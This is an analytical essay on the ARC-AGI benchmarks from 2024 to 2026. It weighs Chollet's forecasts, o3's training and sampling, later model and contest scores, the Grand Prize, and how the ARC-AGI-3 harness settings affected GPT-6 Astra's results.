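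Chollet's comparison was mainly with the GPT series, and he has a good case there. Training on checkable problems was a new idea, at least in commercial models. Once OpenAI had the idea, though, it seems to have got from o1 to o3 largely by scaling it up. The size of the underlying model also mattered. DeepSeek's early attempts failed because the smaller general-purpose models it used repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. The method only worked once the company moved to larger models.

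A related question is whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or brings out those it already had. DeepSeek leaned towards the latter, writing that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that training can move the right answer to the top only if it is already among the model's first 15 or so guesses, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

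On this view, GPT-4o already had some of the ability that Chollet said it lacked, but not reliably enough to show it in a single answer. Greenblatt's experiment supports this, because GPT-4o wrote correct programs for many ARC tasks when he let it try thousands of times.

But bringing out an ability can make a large difference. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete all ten about once in a thousand tries. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete all ten about a third of the time. The model now regularly solves a problem it almost never solved before, using only steps it already knew. Combining known steps in this way is very close to what Chollet meant by adapting to novelty.

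Reinforcement learning also has trouble finding what the model rarely tries. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) notes that gains level off after thousands of training steps, attributes this to too little exploration, and adds Monte Carlo tree search to the training itself.

Researchers have kept building search around finished models, even though OpenAI found that o3 could manage without a hand-made procedure. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold-medal level at the 2025 informatics olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model, by generating many programs, grouping them by behaviour and ranking them. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with a loop that refines solutions over several rounds. In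 *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) called such "refinement loops" the defining theme of 2025. In these loops, a system repeatedly improves its program for a single task. These systems are much closer to what Chollet had recommended than anything OpenAI has disclosed about o3.

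## Did the December scores and his forecasts hold up?

OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 300 of the 400 tasks in ARC-AGI-1's public training set before ARC Prize tested it. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize acknowledged that it had not tested a version without this training. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore tell how much this training contributed to the model's score of 75.7%, or to its 87.5% with more samples.

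### Practice and sampling

Melanie Mitchell liked ARC because, as she read Chollet's 2019 paper, a solver should need almost no practice on such puzzles, learn each rule from a few demonstrations, and ideally use little computation. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* she complained that the leading contest entries of 2024 went against all of this. Their developers made extra puzzles for training, retrained their models on altered copies of each test task's demonstrations, and generated large numbers of candidate answers. As far as she could tell, o3-preview used no extra puzzles, but it used a lot of computation, generating 1,024 samples per task. She first called this "brute-force compute", then conceded that the term was wrong because a trained network generates each attempt rather than trying possibilities blindly.

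The complaint about practice is weak in o3's case. ARC has a training set so that solvers can learn from it, and Mitchell herself noted that researchers are meant to use it to see which concepts the tasks involve. The evaluation tasks have different rules, so remembering the training answers won't solve them. Three hundred tasks is also far fewer than the hundreds of millions of generated puzzles Chollet had in mind when he told Patel what he would count as memorisation.

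Her objection to the sampling is stronger. Even with six samples, o3-preview used about 335,000 tokens on each semi-private task, enough to fill several books. That makes the score weaker evidence of intelligence, although the model still solved puzzles it had not seen before.

Mitchell also thought that 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions. On a set that size, a score of 75.7% has a margin of error of about eight points either way from chance alone. But even 67% would be more than double the 32% that the full o1 scored at high compute.

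She most wanted to know whether o3 used the abstractions that the puzzles were written to test. She gave the example of a neural network trained to play the video game Breakout. It played much worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, so it had apparently never learned what a paddle was. She suggested testing o3 on variants of tasks it had solved, and on the same concepts outside ARC.

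### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it differed from the model ARC Prize had tested in December. The released version was smaller, and OpenAI said it had not trained this version on ARC tasks. ARC Prize published its analysis on 22 April. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

This is close to the missing test of an o3 without ARC training, but too much else had changed. The model was smaller, OpenAI had tuned it for use as a product, and its answers weren't chosen by a vote among six or 1,024 samples. Any of these changes could explain the drop from 75.7% to 53%. Still, 53% is well above o1's 32%, so without practice on ARC the model kept roughly half of the improvement over o1 that o3-preview made with six samples.

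### ARC-AGI-2 and the forecast

In December 2024, before ARC-AGI-2 was released, Chollet used early testing to forecast o3's score on it. He wrote that o3 might score under 30% even at high compute, while a smart person could score over 95% without training.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025. It has the same coloured grids, small number of demonstrations and two attempts, but ARC Prize tried to leave out tasks that brute-force search could solve. Its rules more often have several interacting parts, depend on context, or use a shape as a symbol. In the earlier puzzle with the bars, the corner cell supplied a colour. A harder version might use it to choose the rule, so that red means "recolour the tallest bar" and blue means "remove the shortest", with touching bars counting as one. Each part is easy, but a solver who misses one gets the whole grid wrong.

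ARC Prize also tried the tasks on members of the public. The average tester solved 60%, while a panel of ten people would get 100%. These figures measure different things. Suppose each of ten people has a 60% chance of solving a certain task, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them solves it is:

1 − 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 99.99%

The panel's 100% means that ordinary people can solve the tasks, and 60% is the score to expect from one such person. Neither figure tests Chollet's claim about a smart person, which depends on how the best individuals would score on the whole set.

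His forecast for o3 was right by a wide margin. The released model scored below 3% at both its low and medium settings. ARC Prize estimated from partial testing that o3-preview would have scored about 4% at its lower setting. Judging by Mitchell's figure of about 85% for people on the easy ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, people also found the new puzzles harder, but their scores fell much less than o3's. This suggests o3's skill at the old puzzles was fairly narrow, as Mitchell had suspected.

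Chollet deserves only modest credit for the forecast, because he had already seen early results and was helping to design the test. The outcome does show that in early 2025 people could still write short puzzles that other people could solve and o3 could not.

### How long ARC-AGI-2 lasted

ARC-AGI-2 stayed hard for most of 2025. On 5 December, ARC Prize announced that none of the 1,455 teams in that year's contest had won the Grand Prize. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA came first with 24.03%, using a fine-tuned model with only 4 billion parameters, at a cost of 20 cents a task.

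Commercial models had moved ahead by then. Adaline's *ARC-AGI In 2026* lists Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, with a score of 37.6% at $2.20 a task. According to IntuitionLabs, a system from the company Poetiq that refined its answers over several rounds had reached 54%. Both passed Chollet's 30% mark less than a year after he named it, although he had applied it only to o3. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 60% in early 2026. The later scores for commercial models in this table come from ARC Prize's list of results.

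| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, low and medium effort | under 3% | not given |
| December 2025 | Sorokin and Puget (contest) | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Poetiq | 54% | not given |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% to 75% | not given |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | not given |
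| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | not given |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | not given |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen (contest) | 91.25% | about $0.42 at most |

Models had thus passed 85% by June 2026 at the latest, within 15 months of the benchmark's release. ARC-AGI-1 had lasted five years.

Chollet partly attributed this to AI companies' interest in the test. By the end of 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were reporting ARC scores when they released models. In their report on that year, Chollet and colleagues argued that models still reasoned well only in areas they had knowledge of, and that this had produced new forms of contamination, in which preparing for a benchmark inflates the score. In February 2026, Chollet wrote that the big labs had directly targeted ARC-AGI-2.

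The doubt about practice therefore applies more strongly to these later scores than to o3-preview's. The contest results partly address it, because no company could have trained on the private tasks, though anyone could have trained on similar ones. A high score may also be weak evidence of ability outside the puzzles. In the 2026 contest, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than Chollet thought o3 might score, even though the network is thousands of times smaller than a typical commercial model.

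### The Grand Prize

In December 2024, Chollet promised to keep the Grand Prize competition going until someone produced an efficient, open-source solution that scored 85%. That happened in 2026, on ARC-AGI-2. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the organisers announced on 4 December that four teams had passed 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

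However, winning the Grand Prize no longer required a score of 85%. In *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, ARC Prize offers a $275,000 Grand Prize for the best write-up of a solution, judged on six criteria, and a separate $150,000 bonus for reaching 85%. In another version of the page, ARC Prize promises the Grand Prize to the top score because 2026 was the contest's last year with ARC-AGI-2.

Chen's estimated winnings support the reports that he won the Grand Prize. Faisal puts them at roughly $450,000, including prizes for papers. First place paid $75,000, and splitting the bonus equally among four teams would give each $37,500, so it is hard to reach that total without the Grand Prize.

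Chen's result is a large advance in efficiency. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest's computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, whereas o3-preview needed about $26 a task to score 75.7% on the easier benchmark. Neither news report explains how Chen's system works. Faisal credits the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, which is too vague to show whether the winner used the kind of program search that Chollet recommended.

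### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, ARC Prize opened a different kind of test, ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver plays a simple game without being told the rules or the goal. At each turn it sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and picks a permitted action. It has to work out by experiment what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning.

The score depends on how many actions the solver takes compared with people who are new to the game. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that the penalty for extra actions is squared:

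score for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to 100%

If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model scores 1%. The best verified score at launch was 0.51%. A model that finished every level could still score that low if it wasted enough actions. One critic accused ARC Prize of designing the method to produce low scores.

Others objected to the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the notes a model chooses to write from one move to the next, but discards the rest of its reasoning after each request. A second version, the Provider Adapter, uses the same model but preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it grows too long.

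OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed in July how much a model's settings could affect its score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense long records.

In September OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, nearly reached the maximum score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games, with the total cost of each run:

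| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning raised Astra's score and lowered the cost, because it needed fewer actions. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored almost perfectly at every effort setting shown. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

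OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported only the 99.9% score. Many news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an enormous improvement in two months.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet argued that if a model does well only after people build a harness of elaborate software around it, the intelligence lies in the people who designed the harness. This is a good objection to some harnesses. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. The researchers reported about 99% on the public games, but they had chosen the strategy themselves,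 and they used a stronger model to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better score.

The objection is much weaker against the Provider Adapter, which gives the model no strategy for the games and only lets it remember its own thinking, as any human player does. ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Astra was doing on its own much of what Zeng and colleagues had built a harness to make models do.

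The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, and scores with it have kept rising. Faisal reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the adapter.

In an online discussion that the user intenex started, other participants quoted Chollet's posts. He had written in February that he expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and sooner if the labs targeted it. After Astra's results, he said that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise a lot of people. This was the second time in two years that a model had beaten one of his benchmarks well before he expected.

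### Can people still write tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI?

In December 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer write tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI. His first evidence that they still could was that o3-preview missed about 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, even at high compute. ARC Prize described the tasks o3-preview missed as straightforward for people.

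ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 gave stronger evidence. People could solve both, but the leading models scored very low on both at first. The ARC-AGI-3 evidence is less clear, because its early scores also reflected the squared penalty and the limits on memory. By this test, though, Chollet was right that o3 was not AGI, and neither were the models of early 2026.

The test is harder to apply to the models of late 2026. The best scores are now 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the last with reasoning preserved. High scores on three benchmarks don't prove that nobody could write a fourth that would stump a model. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". That is reasonable, but it means the test can show only that AGI has not arrived, because people can always keep looking for another task.

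ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require genuinely new ideas rather than known ones. If ordinary people find the tasks easy and the best models fail, Chollet can again say that AGI has not arrived by the standard he set in 2024. But most people seldom produce such ideas, and if they fail too, the benchmark will be measuring something more demanding than that standard.
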